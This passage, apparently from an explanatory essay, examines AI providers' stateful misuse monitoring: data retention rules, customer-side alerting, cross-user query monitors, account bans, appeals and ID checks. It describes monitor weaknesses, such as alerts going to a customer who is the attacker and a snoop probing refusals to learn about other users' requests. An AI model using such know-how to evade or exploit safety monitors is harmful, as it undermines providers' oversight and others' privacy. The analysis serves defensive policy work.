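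Many businesses pay for zero data retention, under which the provider processes each conversation and then discards it. Law firms and hospitals, for example, might want this. Discarding conversations also removes the record that a stateful defense needs, so Anthropic's June rule forced these customers to choose between zero data retention and the strongest models.

Anthropic has since relaxed its 30-day data retention rule. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that businesses objected because the rule made it hard to use the models with sensitive information. The replacement is a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The 30-day rule remains the default for customers who connect directly to models such as Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, but the company can authorize exceptions.

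Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. If the automated system flags something, the alert goes to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads it. The customer has to employ people to review the alerts.

Alerting the customer should work well against a rogue employee, because the employer has strong reason to investigate. It would do little if the customer receiving the alert is the attacker, or a reseller who profits from ignoring it. Anthropic's decisions about whom to authorize therefore matter a great deal. Separate records may also make it harder to connect fragments of an attack that arrive through different customers.

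OpenAI's planned system, Private Safety Processing, handles alerts differently. Axios reported in August 2026 that it checks related requests for misuse and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or answers. The records stay on the customer's systems or in storage that OpenAI runs with the customer's keys. OpenAI would at least learn of possible misuse, but without the text, its staff might find it hard to tell a false alarm from an attack.

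Stored conversations can also contain data about people who never chose the provider. When several Chinese labs secretly forwarded their users' requests to Claude, Anthropic received the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people. Some of them thought they were using another company's model, and no privacy notice from Anthropic could have reached them.

Redwood Research suggests that providers tell people that conversations with powerful models aren't private, much like emails to a contractor. That would be honest, but people who expect no privacy may avoid asking about an illness or a legal problem. The warning also wouldn't reduce the damage if someone stole the records.

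### What a refusal can reveal about other users

A shared query history can leak information even if nobody breaks into it, as Debenedetti and colleagues showed for Blacklight in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. Any defense whose answer to one person depends on what others have asked could leak in the same way.

Text monitors that compare requests across users, such as TwinGate and the clustering monitor, could leak information about other users' requests. For example, a company that suspected a rival of working on a certain problem could send a borderline request about it. A refusal might suggest that somebody had been asking similar questions.

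The signal would probably be much weaker than with Blacklight, because a language model refuses requests for many other reasons, and a randomized one may refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. The snoop could average over many tries, but those tries would also appear in the history and might trigger the monitor.

Providers can reduce the leak by keeping the query history from affecting the immediate answer. If a match instead leads to a review and perhaps a ban some days later, the snoop learns little from any single request. The drawback is that the model answers the request in the meantime.

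### Shared accounts and appeals

People who share an account also share its history. If a student in a research group tries a jailbreak out of curiosity, the provider may ban the whole group. The same risk arises when a provider links accounts that belong to different people.

Even when a provider links accounts correctly, many of them may have been used only for ordinary work. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a small team in Russia that was developing software for attack drones, and found that eight of the accounts had been used only for normal freelance jobs. Banning all of a team's accounts makes sense when the same people control them, but it's much harder to justify when the only connection is a payment card or a network that strangers might share.

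Users who think Anthropic banned them by mistake can submit an appeal form, and its safety staff will investigate. In the example above, more than 99% of flagged users were innocent. If a provider banned people on a flag alone, it could restore every account that appealed and nearly always be right, but it would also readmit every attacker who appealed. Reviewers therefore need evidence that the monitor didn't have in order to tell attackers from innocent users.

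Flagged users can offer an employer's letter or a project description as evidence of legitimate work, but this favors people at established institutions. A self-taught security tester may have only the flagged conversations to show. Explaining the decision would help that person respond, but a detailed explanation would also show attackers what to change.

Identity checks exclude some people before they can build a query history. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs, student cards or temporary paper documents. Someone waiting for a replacement passport may have no other accepted ID, and so can't use the capabilities that require a check until it arrives.
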